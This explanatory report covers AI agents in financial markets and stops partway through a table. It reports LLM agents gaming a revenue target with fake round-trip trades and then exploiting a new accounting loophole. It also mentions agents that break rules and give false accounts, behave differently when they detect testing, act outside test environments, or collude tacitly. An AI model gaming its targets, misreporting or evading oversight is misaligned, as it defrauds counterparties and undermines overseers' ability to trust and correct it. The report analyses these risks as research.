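*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested later models in a simulated coffee trade, where LLM agents ran six firms that traded with one another. The researchers saw no misconduct when the agents only had to maximise profit. They then gave the agents running two rival coffee roasters a revenue target higher than any model had reached without a target, and warned them that they would lose their roles if they missed it.

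OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ran one roaster, proposed that the two firms sell each other the same amount of coffee at an inflated price. In one run, each sold the other 30 kg at about 60 times the market price and booked $30,000 of revenue. Whether the trade went ahead depended on the model running the rival firm. The table shows how many of three runs included such a trade.

| Model running the rival firm | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target, with stock revalued at the end |
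|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time, saying the revenue would have no economic substance. The last column shows the effect of better accounting. Once the simulation wrote unsold stock down to market prices, inflated trades were no longer profitable and became rare. The two GPT-6 Astra agents then raised their reported profit another way, by selling stock to each other at the highest price the revaluation would accept.

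Adding one sentence to the instructions, either forbidding fraud or warning of an audit, ended the inflated trades. This is encouraging because a bank's instructions would normally say much more about fraud. But each pairing was run only three times, and the original prompt had told the agents that only revenue counted and that how they reached the target was up to them.

### Rogue traders, human and artificial

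Some bank traders have long broken their limits and lied about it. Nick Leeson hid losses in an error account until they reached more than £800 million and brought down the British bank Barings in 1995. Jérôme Kerviel cost Société Générale €4.9 billion in 2008 after entering fake trades that seemed to cancel out his real bets. Kweku Adoboli, who also used fake trades, lost UBS $2.3 billion in 2011. All three went to prison.

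The LLMs in the experiments similarly broke a rule under pressure and then gave a false account of it. Brunnermeier argues that rogue AI trading would be harder to detect, because people can't explain the system's strategy and never fully specify its goal. This argument is convincing for a position like the one that escaped the value-at-risk limit, because there would be no broken rule or cover-up to detect.

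It is less clear that AI poses a greater risk of secret losses than human traders do. Leeson could hide his losses because he controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it. A bank can keep an AI agent away from its accounting records, log every order and test thousands of copies before using one. However, a fault in a popular model could appear at every firm that uses it, whereas a human rogue trader is usually one employee at one bank.

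A human trader who breaches a limit risks losing a bonus, a career or their freedom. These penalties did not stop Leeson, Kerviel or Adoboli, but they presumably deter many others. They can't deter an AI system in the same way, because it has no savings or reputation of its own to protect and does not fear prison. According to the Systemic Risk Centre article, supervisors must therefore act through the bank, which then has to control its AI. The bank can retrain the system, change its instructions or reduce its authority.

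Even so, mentioning penalties can change what an LLM does, as the audit warning did in the coffee trade. In the seashell test, models were less likely to misuse customers' money if the prompt described a regulated industry with punishments. The prospect of an internal audit had the expected effect only on o1-preview. Biancotti and colleagues think most of the other models responded as if the audit concerned lost profits rather than misconduct. Threats can also backfire, since the threat of replacement was part of the pressure in the tests that produced false accounts and inflated sales.

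### From the laboratory to the bank

These experiments show what models can do in situations that researchers designed to provoke misbehavior. Li and colleagues say their results can't be used to estimate how often agents will misbehave in real use. Their simulated workplaces contained deliberate loopholes, whereas a bank would normally have other controls that might catch or block a bad order.

The tests could also make models look safer than they are. Some models behave differently when they find signs that someone is testing or monitoring them, and Brunnermeier concludes that passing a test before deployment may therefore be weaker evidence of how a model will behave later. In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories acted outside the test environments they were supposed to stay in.

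To predict how often a deployed agent will break a rule, a bank needs to know how often following the rule will conflict with the agent's target. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions a month and breaks the rule in 20% of such conflicts. The bank should expect 20 violations a month if a conflict arises once in 10,000 decisions, but only one every five months if it arises once in a million. The experiments offer a rough guide to how often agents break rules when there is a conflict, but none measures how often such conflicts arise at a real bank.

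## What happens when many AI systems trade and move money at once?

AI agents can cause a crash together even when each one keeps to its goals and limits, because each agent's orders change the prices that the others respond to. A bank can therefore test its own agent thoroughly and still not know what the market will do.

Suppose several firms use agents that sell a little whenever prices fall, which is a sensible way to limit losses. After every 1% fall, each agent sells enough to push the price down by another 0.01%. That fall leads to more selling, and so on in smaller and smaller rounds. If all the agents together add a further fall of *f* for each 1% fall, where 0.5% counts as *f* = 0.5, bad news that would have lowered the price by 1% lowers it by

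1% × (1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³ + …) = 1% ÷ (1 − *f*), provided *f* is below 1.

| Firms with such an agent | Further fall after each 1% | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 80 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 90 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 95 | 0.95% | 20% |

The fall is five times as large with 90 firms as with 50, even though each agent behaves the same way. With 100 firms, the selling would continue until someone else stepped in to buy. Each firm can measure how its own agent responds to a fall, but to predict the size of the fall it would also need to know how many competitors have similar agents. Pension funds lacked the same information before the crash of 1987.

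The combined effect of real agents would be harder to calculate, because their strategies differ and change. Brunnermeier argues that people would also become less willing to buy when prices fell. Someone who can't tell why an asset's price has dropped doesn't know whether the asset is now cheap or about to fall further. Human traders who would normally absorb part of a shock might then stay out of the market or sell too.

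The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised a similar concern in November 2026. According to Business Quarter, the committee thinks widespread use of AI agents could make deposits and investments move faster and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if every system pursues its intended goal.

### Acting alike

Herding occurs when many participants act the same way at the same time. AI agents can herd without copying one another if they rely on the same model or the same data.

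Suppose each of 100 funds uses a model that wrongly signals "sell" on one day in twenty. If the errors are independent, an average of five funds sell by mistake each day, and the chance of 20 or more doing so on a given day is less than one in a million. If all the funds use the same model and data, the average is still five a day, but all 100 sell by mistake on one day in twenty and none do on the other 19.

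*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that markets in general can produce sensible prices even if individual traders are naive, but only if the traders' errors are independent.

Two funds that use the same supplier's LLM can still trade differently, because they can give it different data, goals and limits. British firms' reliance on a few suppliers therefore does not show how similar their decisions are.

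Treasury & Risk's *AI's speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025) reports that Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said generative AI could lead to herding and make markets more volatile. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that AI agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same triggers, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

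The experimental evidence is less worrying than these warnings. Economists repeated a trading experiment, previously run with people, using LLMs. Participants take turns trading an asset, and each sees the earlier trades and a private clue about the asset's value. In the basic version, the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed, so participants do best to follow their own clue. LLMs did this more reliably than people.

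In another version, the traders knew that others had probably acted on real news, while the market maker thought this unlikely. The price therefore moved too slowly, and following the crowd could be profitable. LLMs could still herd here when instructed to maximise profit, as a trading firm would probably instruct them to do. Each AI participant in these tests was the average of four LLMs' answers, which would have hidden some of the differences between models.

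In 2025, the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues put LLMs in another classic experiment, in which human traders often bid an asset far above its known value before the price collapses. The LLMs mostly kept the price close to that value, but their strategies varied less than people's. A market of such traders might have fewer bubbles but react more uniformly to a shock the models weren't prepared for.

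Giving LLMs different instructions can restore some variety in how they trade. In a simulated stock market that the finance researcher Alejandro Lopez-Lira built in 2025, LLMs kept to the roles in their prompts. Some bought shares that looked underpriced, some followed recent price movements and others acted as market makers. The market still produced bubbles at times. Lopez-Lira warned that LLMs could destabilise real markets because they respond similarly to similar prompts.

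In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, launched *Project Logos* with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project uses a simulated market in which LLM agents act as portfolio managers. Researchers plan to compare these agents with simpler ones that follow fixed rules, find out what makes the LLM agents' behaviour correlated, see whether they amplify stress, and explore ways of changing their behaviour. The BIS lists the project as ongoing and has published its aims but no results.

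Breeden told members of Parliament in April 2026 that the Bank's testing would focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. Project Logos could show which features of an agent lead to herding. To estimate how likely herding is in practice, the Bank would also need to know how many firms use agents with those features.

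### How a run starts

In a run, investors or depositors rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. Suppose 100 investors each have £1,000 in a fund. The fund has £30,000 in cash, enough to repay 30 of them, and £70,000 in bonds. The fund could sell the bonds for their full value over several months, but a quick sale would raise only 80% of that.

If 30 investors leave, the others lose nothing. If 50 leave, the fund needs another £20,000 and must sell £25,000 of bonds to raise it. It then has £45,000 left for the 50 who stayed, or £900 each.

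| Investors who leave | Bonds the fund must sell | Left for each investor who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | £1,000 |
| 50 | £25,000 | £900 |
| 70 | £50,000 | £667 |
| 86 | £70,000 | Nothing |

An investor who expects more than 30 people to leave should therefore try to leave early, while one who expects the others to stay has no reason to rush. A run can therefore start simply because investors expect one, even if the bonds are as sound as before.

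Now suppose 12 investors withdraw in an ordinary month because they need the money, and the other 88 use AI agents that can see how many have left. If all the agents wait until 30 investors have gone, the remaining 70 then try to leave at once. The fund can repay only 56 of them, so they get back an average of £800 each. An agent set to leave after 25 withdrawals would get the full £1,000. If the other agents can anticipate this, they do better to leave after 20, which gives the first agent a reason to leave earlier still. The tipping point can keep falling from 30 to 12, and an ordinary month's withdrawals would then empty the fund.

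People can reason like this too, but few check a fund's withdrawals every minute or try to work out everyone else's tipping point. Many real funds report withdrawals only after a delay, which would make it harder for agents to watch one another.

Leaving early costs money, which limits how far the tipping point falls. If leaving costs an investor £10 in fees and lost interest, and a run would cost them £200 on average, leaving is worthwhile only when the chance of a run is above 5%. If an agent cuts the cost of leaving to £1, that threshold falls to 0.5%. An agent that makes switching cheaper can therefore make its owner's money more likely to move on a weak warning, even if it judges the danger no better than a person.

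### Bank runs in minutes

The main obstacle to moving a bank deposit is often the time and attention it takes. Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, discussed how AI agents might change this in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), he said that customers have had to order each transfer themselves until now. An agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at the bank and move the money at once. If many customers had similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, too fast for banks to raise cash or regulators to intervene.

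Bank runs were already getting faster without AI agents. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers used phones and computers to try to withdraw $42 billion in one day. US congressman Bill Foster told banking regulators in June 2026 that with AI agents the bank could have failed in seconds rather than hours, according to Banking Dive. Seconds may be an exaggeration, since banks can hold large transfers for fraud checks, but even an hour would leave a bank little time to arrange an emergency loan.

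AI agents are less likely to cause bank runs by small savers, whose deposits are insured. The US government guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each insured bank, and more than 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits by value were above that limit. An agent that took insurance into account would have little reason to move a small balance because the bank might fail. It might also make runs less likely by spreading a large balance over several banks in advance. But insurance would not stop agents from moving money for a better interest rate. A bank might then have to pay depositors more or keep more cash, even if nobody doubted its soundness.

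Barr also said that large banks had found AI assistants trying to act in customers' accounts and could not confirm that the customers had authorised them. He did not name the banks or say how many incidents there were. These reports show that outside agents are trying to reach bank accounts, but not that they have moved enough money to threaten a bank. Barr said he was speaking only for himself and was optimistic about AI's long-term promise if people manage the risks.

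### When trial and error teaches investors to run

How an AI investor behaves in a run on a fund may depend on how it learns. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared two kinds of AI system as investors in a simplified fund. Each investor had to choose between staying in the fund and redeeming, which means taking its money out. The researchers varied the fund's economic fundamentals, the underlying conditions that determine whether it is worth staying.

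One group used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated value, *Q*, for each action in each situation. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random. After each choice, it updates its estimate by the rule

*Q*new(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × *Q*old(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)].

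Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action taken, and *r* is the reward that followed. The last term is the highest estimate for any action *a′* in the next situation, *s′*. The number *γ* determines how much future rewards count, and *α* determines how quickly new experience replaces old estimates.

The other group consisted of LLMs, which received a description of the situation in a prompt and drew on what they had learned from text. All the Q-learning investors redeemed even when strong fundamentals gave them no reason to, whereas none of the LLMs redeemed in that case. When the fundamentals were at intermediate levels, some LLMs redeemed and others stayed, and it was hard to predict how many would redeem.

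Anand and colleagues trace the runs among Q-learning programs to the "hot stove effect". A cat that burns itself on a hot stove may avoid cold stoves too, so it never finds out that they are safe. Suppose a program estimates that it will get £1,020 if it stays and £1,000 if it redeems. It ignores future rewards (*γ* = 0) and gives new experience a weight of 10% (*α* = 0.1). The program stays, but many others happen to redeem, and it gets back only £700. Its new estimate for staying is 0.9 × £1,020 + 0.1 × £700, or £988, which is below its estimate for redeeming.

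The program now prefers to redeem. Even if staying would pay more in most later rounds, the program will rarely choose it, so it will rarely correct its low estimate of what staying pays. A lucky result has a less lasting effect, because the program keeps choosing the action that produced it and learns from later rounds that its estimate was too high. When all the programs learn this way, each one's redemptions can also make the others more likely to learn to redeem.

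Neither kind of system was safer in every respect. Q-learning investors withdrew their money when they should not have, but did so predictably. The LLMs made better choices in good conditions, but their withdrawals in middling conditions would have been harder for a fund manager to plan for. Real investors, however, have more choices than staying or leaving, and firms can train their systems on past crises as well as by trial and error.

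### Collusion without an agreement

Tacit collusion keeps prices or profits near cartel levels without any agreement or communication. In trading, it can mean that each trader buys less than they would under competition.

Suppose two traders know that a share priced at £100 is worth £112. Every 10 shares they buy raise the price by £1 and, for simplicity, both pay the final price.

| A buys | B buys | Final price | A's profit | B's profit |
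|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 shares | 40 shares | £108 | £160 | £160 |
| 30 shares | 30 shares | £106 | £180 | £180 |
| 45 shares | 30 shares | £107.50 | £202.50 | £135 |

If both traders buy 40 shares, neither can gain by changing only its own order. Each would earn £20 more if both bought 30, but A could then gain another £22.50 by buying 45. B can discourage this by buying more in later rounds. If A's large order led both traders to buy 40 for the next two rounds, A would gain £22.50 once and then lose £40. The traders can therefore keep their orders small without contacting each other.

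People who sell to these traders receive £106 a share instead of £108. Other investors also lose information, because the higher price would have been closer to the true value of £112.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learning programs setting prices for goods could learn this kind of behaviour. The programs kept prices above the competitive level and punished rivals that lowered theirs. The finance researchers Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji then asked whether the same could happen in a financial market.

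In the simulation, a few speculators learn an asset's value at the start of each round and choose how much to buy or sell. Other investors place random orders, and a third group buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and random traders, but not who placed them. The speculators can't communicate or see one another's orders.

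Each speculator is a Q-learning program that uses the update rule above. The situation *s* consists of the last round's price and the asset's current value, and the action *a* is the size of the order. The reward *r* is the profit, which is the number of units bought times the difference between value and price. The rule contains no instruction to cooperate.

The programs still earned more than they would have in a competitive market, by trading too little on the information they had. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes two ways this happened.

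The programs sometimes learned to punish one another, as B does in the example. They could detect a rival's large order only through its effect on the price, so this kind of collusion arose only when price efficiency and information asymmetry were not too high. If random orders move the price a lot, for instance, a speculator can't tell whether a rival has placed a large order.

Collusion could also result from a shared learning error, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A program places a large order, loses money because of other people's random trades, and rarely tries a large order again. If every program makes this mistake, they all trade cautiously and earn more, without any threat of punishment. This happened even in efficient markets, where such threats did not work.

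In both cases, prices conveyed less information and the market was less liquid. A regulator who examined the programs might find a pattern of punishment in the first case, but in the second would find only traders that were each too cautious.

Brunnermeier cites the same research to suggest that AI traders could jointly manipulate prices. In a "pump and dump", traders push up an asset's price and then sell to latecomers. If many small AI traders did this together without communicating, perhaps none would be large enough to stand out as the manipulator. Such manipulation is easier in an illiquid market, where even small orders move the price.

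### Does the collusion survive outside the simulation?

Some of the best evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing algorithms around 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted the software. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that the increase took a couple of years, about as long as people have taken to reach collusive prices elsewhere. Assad and colleagues had to infer from price patterns which stations used algorithms, and they couldn't see how the software worked. Petrol stations also have only a few nearby rivals, whereas a widely traded share may have thousands of buyers and sellers.

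Q-learning may be a poor guide to how real firms set prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the research, found little evidence that firms widely use it. The review also describes experiments in which collusion disappeared when the programs tried enough random actions, or when researchers moved trained programs into a market unlike the one they were trained in.

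Slow learning is another obstacle to collusion. A Q-learning program has to estimate the value of every action in every situation, and it can't learn to collude while its rivals are still acting at random, because they aren't yet punishing anyone. Simulated sellers have often needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on high prices. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years. Trading programs act much faster, but the market may change before they finish learning. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) points out that simulations usually assume that economic conditions stay the same.

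Whether trading programs collude may depend as much on how a market sets prices as on the programs themselves. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes simulated auctions in which Q-learning bidders colluded when the winner paid its own bid but competed when the winner paid the second-highest bid.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work arguing that prices above the competitive level are not enough to prove it. By that standard, Dou and colleagues' cautious traders may not be colluding. The distinction matters to a court deciding whether a firm broke the law, but other investors get the same poor prices either way.

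LLMs may avoid some of these obstacles because they don't have to learn a market from nothing. In experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), LLMs that set prices for competing sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. That Q-learning programs learn slowly is therefore little reassurance about LLMs, though a simulated market with a few sellers is far simpler than a stock exchange.

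### Calm markets and crowded trades

AI could make markets steadier most of the time but more fragile in a crisis. In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, explored this possibility by imagining a trading agent named Val that is better than people at estimating what assets are worth. Val buys underpriced assets and sells overpriced ones, which brings prices closer to their true values.

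Investors move their money to Val and similar agents, and human traders leave the market. As more agents trade on the same price differences, the differences shrink. If a trade that used to earn 1% now earns 0.5%, a fund must borrow and invest twice as much to make the same profit, so it loses twice as much if the price moves the wrong way.

Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners. Early in 1998 it held about $25 of assets, mostly bought with borrowed money, for every dollar of its own, so a 4% fall in their value would have wiped it out. After Russia defaulted on some of its debt that August, LTCM lost so much that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue by other banks.

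Another of Hall's imagined agents profits by predicting what other traders will have to do. If the agent infers that a large fund must sell, it sells first and buys back later at a lower price. This can profit the agent's owner even if the asset was already underpriced, but it makes the price fall further.

Hall was describing possible future agents and said he was not seeing these problems in the market at the time. He believed firms used deep learning to find trading ideas and then carried them out with simpler, more predictable programs. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Hall was warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Barr raised similar concerns about collusion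 and manipulation four days later. Agents' authority was still limited, and both men were warning about what might happen if firms gave them more.

Cook (2025), in *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability*, said that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability. AI speeds up research, so a small fund could study companies it previously had no time to examine. Brunnermeier notes that Go players developed more varied strategies by working with AI, and traders might do the same. Hall accepted that AI traders might prove as diverse as the people they replaced, but thought they would more likely become more alike.

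Diversity among the agents could make falls much smaller. In the example with 90 identical agents, bad news that would by itself have lowered the price by 1% led to a fall of 10%. If 40 of those agents bought after a fall instead of selling, and traded in the same amounts, they would offset most of the selling by the other 50. The remaining selling would lower the price by only another 0.1%, for a total fall of about 1.1%.

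Hall expects agents to become more alike because people differ partly through their limitations. No human trader can read everything, so each notices different things. If AI systems can all read nearly everything, and firms agree on the best way to build them, investors have less reason to pay for an alternative. But a strategy usually earns less as more traders adopt it, which rewards anyone who finds a different one. Markets may therefore encourage more variety than Go, where a good move stays just as valuable when other players use it in their own games.

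Funds with different strategies can also start to trade alike in a crisis, when they may all need to raise cash. The hedge fund LTCM had spread its bets over many countries and markets, but those bets lost money together in 1998, partly because other firms had made the same bets and were selling too.

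## Can supervisors and central banks still steer the system?

Supervisors steer banks with rules and penalties. They might require a bank to fund at least 5% of its assets with shareholders' money, and fine it or restrict its business if it doesn't. Central banks set a short-term interest rate, and in a crisis they lend to banks or buy bonds that few others want.

The tools of supervisors and central banks work mostly through other people's reactions. When a central bank raises its rate from 4% to 4.25%, this affects a homebuyer mainly because traders revise their forecasts of interest rates over the next several years, which changes the cost of a fixed-rate mortgage. A supervisor who tightens a rule also needs some idea of how banks will respond. Officials know only roughly how people will react, from decades of watching them trade and lend.

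Some of that knowledge would go out of date if AI agents made more of the decisions. Many speakers at a meeting of central bankers in Sintra, Portugal, feared that AI could cause disruption that finance officials had few if any tools to stop, according to The Star's *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

### Penalties stop at the bank

Economists describe supervision as a principal–agent problem. The supervisor (the principal) wants the bank (the agent) to act in society's interest but can't watch everything the bank does, so the supervisor relies on fines and the threat of a bad reputation. Danielsson and Uthemann argue in the Systemic Risk Centre article that AI adds a second agent, which the bank must control even though penalties don't affect it.

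If a bank is fined £50 million because its human traders misreported trades, it can dismiss some of them and cut the others' bonuses, and those who remain will probably be more careful. If an AI agent misreported the trades, the bank's engineers have to find the cause, correct it and test the correction. The fine gives them a strong reason to fix the agent, but they may not know how.

Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that the current system of supervision is not very effective at controlling fast-moving AI. However, supervisors have long dealt with software, which punishment can't deter, by penalizing the firms that use it. The SEC fined Knight Capital over its software, and a broker can respond to such a penalty by adding checks and limits. Penalties work least well when a bank can neither explain its AI system nor manage without it.

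### Gaps in the rules

Banks have always looked for ways to take more risk than the rules are meant to allow. A rule might, for example, limit a bank's assets to 25 times its shareholders' money. A bank with £4 billion from shareholders could then own £100 billion of assets, and a 4% fall in their value would wipe out the shareholders' money. The same rule might count derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows some other asset, at only a tenth of that asset's value.

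The bank sells £50 billion of its assets and signs derivative contracts that give it the same gains and losses. Because the contracts count as only £5 billion, the bank can spend £45 billion of the proceeds on new assets and use the rest to repay debt. It still has £100 billion of assets under the rule, but it now gains and loses on £145 billion, and a fall of 2.8% would wipe it out.

The figures are invented, but *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) gives a similar example of how a bank could use AI to get round a limit on borrowing. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that supervisors still work largely from periodic reports, inspections and conversations. A bank's AI could try thousands of combinations of contracts between one inspection and the next.

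Other rules could fail without anyone trying to avoid them. Under the liquidity coverage ratio, a bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. A bank that expects £8 billion of withdrawals in that time complies if it holds £8 billion of government bonds. But if AI agents at other firms withdrew the £8 billion in an afternoon, the bank would have to raise cash on all its bonds at once.

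Danielsson and Uthemann don't measure how much faster AI finds gaps than people do. The simulated coffee trade offers a little evidence, because two AI agents found a new way to inflate their profits after researchers changed the accounting to remove the old one. But avoidance was common before AI. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, note that some of the banks with the highest reported capital before the 2008 crisis failed.

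Authorities can use the same technology to find gaps in the rules first. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest translating the rulebook into a form that a computer can check for contradictions, then simulating behaviour that the rules fail to cover. This could remove many gaps before a rule takes effect, but a bank needs to find only one serious gap that the supervisor missed.

### Prices that officials can't interpret

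Central banks learn about the economy partly from market prices. Suppose the yield on ten-year government bonds rises from 4% to 4.4% in a week. If traders now expect more inflation, the central bank may want to raise its interest rate. If funds are selling bonds because they need cash, a higher rate could make things worse. Officials can compare the yield with other prices and talk to traders, but they still need to know roughly how traders turn news into orders.

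Brunnermeier argues that if orders came from AI systems that nobody could interpret, the information behind those orders would still affect the price, but officials could no longer infer that information from the price.

Part of the price also reflects what traders think the central bank will do. If 0.3 points of the 0.4-point rise were a response to the governor's latest speech, officials who took the whole rise as news about inflation would be reacting mostly to the bank's own message. Economists call this the hall-of-mirrors problem. To subtract their own influence, officials need a model of how the market interprets them, and Brunnermeier thinks AI would leave them without one.

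Traders' AI would have plenty of material to learn from about the central bank, such as its speeches, minutes and past decisions. Researchers have already used LLMs to simulate the committee that sets US interest rates, and Brunnermeier says this could help traders predict its decisions. Traders using AI would then understand the central bank better than it understands them, an imbalance he calls asymmetric understanding.

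Usually, though, central banks want traders to predict them. If traders expect a rate rise, long-term rates go up before the central bank acts, and sometimes it never has to. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, compared this in 2005 to Diego Maradona's run against England in the 1986 World Cup. Maradona could run almost straight past the defenders because they expected him to turn.

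Prices were hard to interpret even before AI agents, as the 2014 jump in US Treasury prices showed. A central bank would keep direct control of its short-term rate whether humans or AI agents were trading. It could still make borrowing more expensive by raising that rate, but it would be less sure how much a given rise would affect mortgages and company loans.

The economist Lenzu takes a milder view than Brunnermeier, arguing that central banks need to adjust how they work but not change their goals. He also describes a risk unrelated to opaque traders, which is that AI might at first make companies less efficient while enthusiasm for it pushes up share prices. The central bank could then face inflation and a fragile financial system at the same time, and an interest rate is a poor tool for dealing with both.

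### When policy changes behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that policymakers can't safely use past behaviour to predict the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This is known as the Lucas critique.

Suppose that for ten years, every 5% fall in bond prices has forced funds that bought bonds with borrowed money to sell £10 billion of them. The central bank sees this in its data and announces that it will buy £10 billion of bonds after any 5% fall. The funds now expect smaller losses, so they borrow twice as much, and the next 5% fall forces them to sell £20 billion. The central bank's data were accurate, but they stopped predicting the funds' sales once its announcement led the funds to borrow more.

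Economists usually respond by modelling what people want and what limits them, since these change less than their behaviour does. If a fund wants profit but must keep a deposit with its lender, an economist can estimate how the fund would react to an untried policy.

Brunnermeier says the critique raises two problems when the traders are AI agents. First, they may adapt to a new policy faster and more thoroughly than people, so past patterns break down sooner. Second, economists can't rely on their usual response, because nobody can translate what the agents have learned into stable aims. An agent's behaviour may shift with its instructions, its training or whether it expects to be watched. Officials could still test agents in many situations, but the results might not apply to the next version or under the next policy.

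But AI might make the Lucas critique less of a problem than it is with people. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that people in financial markets probably don't know themselves how they would react to a future rule or crisis. A saved copy of an AI agent can give an answer, and officials could ask it the same question thousands of times with small changes. This would help only for as long as the firm kept using that version.

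### Traders who arrange their own rescue

Suppose ten funds each buy £20 billion of government bonds, using £1 billion of their own money and £19 billion of borrowed money. A 5% fall in bond prices would wipe out each fund's own money. If only one fund did this, the central bank could let it fail. If all ten had to sell at once, £200 billion of bonds would come onto the market and the government might struggle to borrow, so the central bank would probably step in. The funds therefore keep the profits in calm years while the public bears part of the risk.

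Financial dominance occurs when fear of a financial crisis forces a central bank to cut interest rates or put off raising them. Brunnermeier argues that AI traders could create this situation deliberately and hide that they were doing so. He compares it to AlphaGo's 37th move, whose purpose the experts understood only later. Officials might lend to firms that seemed short of cash, then discover that the firms had been insolvent and had positioned themselves to qualify for help.

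However, investors can be rescued without having planned for it. In September 2022, British pension funds that had borrowed to increase their exposure to government bonds had to sell as prices fell, and the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to steady the market. Limiting how much funds can borrow would help whether they were trying to force a rescue or were merely careless, so the case for such limits is stronger than the evidence that AI would deliberately force one, which is purely theoretical.

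A joint trap would also require many systems to take similar positions. In his reply at Jackson Hole, Rajan asked three chatbots to make "Mary had a little lamb" more elegant and got three different poems. He suggested that differences in how companies build and train AI would make coordination harder. Poetry is weak evidence about trading, and traders who all want the same profit have more reason to converge. But Brunnermeier also has no direct evidence that AI systems would coordinate against a central bank.

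### Blunt rules, chance and going around the market

Brunnermeier's first remedy is to replace finely tuned rules with strict, simple ones. A finely tuned rule might require a bank to have £2 of shareholders' money for every £100 of safe mortgages and £8 for every £100 of business loans. This rewards the bank for making business loans look like safe mortgages. A simple rule might require £5 for both.

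The blunt rule treats good and bad risks alike, as Brunnermeier admits. Mortgages become more expensive for safe borrowers, and the bank has a reason to make riskier loans because they earn more interest for the same £5. Blunt rules can also have gaps. The bank got round the limit of 25 times shareholders' money because somebody had to decide how to count derivatives. Counting them at the full value of the assets they follow would close that gap, but would also penalise banks that use derivatives to reduce their risk.

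Brunnermeier's second remedy is genuine randomness. Central banks have often been vague about when they would rescue a bank, so that nobody could count on a rescue. He expects AI to work out any hidden pattern in their decisions, so only random decisions would be reliably unpredictable.

If a central bank always buys bonds once prices have fallen by 10%, a fund can borrow up to the point where it would only just survive a 10% fall. If a computer instead picks the threshold at random between 5% and 15%, that fund has a 50% chance of failing before the central bank buys, so it would need to borrow less to be safe.

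The drawback is that the central bank might have to let a market collapse at 12% because the computer had picked 14% as the threshold for intervening, then explain this to Parliament. It would be tempted to step in early, and traders would know that. Brunnermeier himself argues that central banks can't credibly promise to withhold rescues, and a promise to stick to a randomly chosen threshold seems no easier to keep.

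A third option is for the central bank to bypass the market. It could trade long-term bonds directly, steer loans to particular borrowers or offer the public digital money that pays interest. If savers held accounts paying 4% at the central bank, a rise to 4.25% would reach them the same day without relying on traders. Traders would have less leverage over the central bank if they knew it could use these methods, even if it rarely did.

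Brunnermeier compares this to some poorer countries, where small bond markets lead central banks to rely on direct controls such as limits on lending. Officials there play a larger part in the economy, and their control is less precise. Savers might also move money out of ordinary banks, which would then have less to lend. And traders can bet against a fixed price that a central bank is defending, as they did in September 1992, when Britain failed to keep the pound within its agreed range against other European currencies.

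Reuters journalist Ann Saphir noted that direct intervention in credit markets and larger central bank holdings go against the preferences of Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, and many of his counterparts. Greater secrecy would also reverse decades of clearer communication, which many people credit with calming markets. Susan Collins, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, told Saphir that stark alternatives like Brunnermeier's could help start a robust conversation, but she and other officials were more concerned with more immediate problems. Rajan concluded that policy changes would need more experience and debate.

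### Asking the banks' AI systems

Danielsson and Uthemann think authorities should respond to AI mainly by using it themselves. They propose connecting an authority's AI system directly to those of private firms to test how the firms' systems would respond in a given situation.

Suppose a central bank wants to know what would happen if bad news lowered bond prices by 3%. It puts the question to every large bank's system, and the answers add up to £6 billion of sales. The central bank estimates that these sales would lower prices by another 1%, so it asks again about a 4% fall. It repeats the process until the answers stop changing.

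| Round | Fall in price that the banks' systems consider | Total they would sell |
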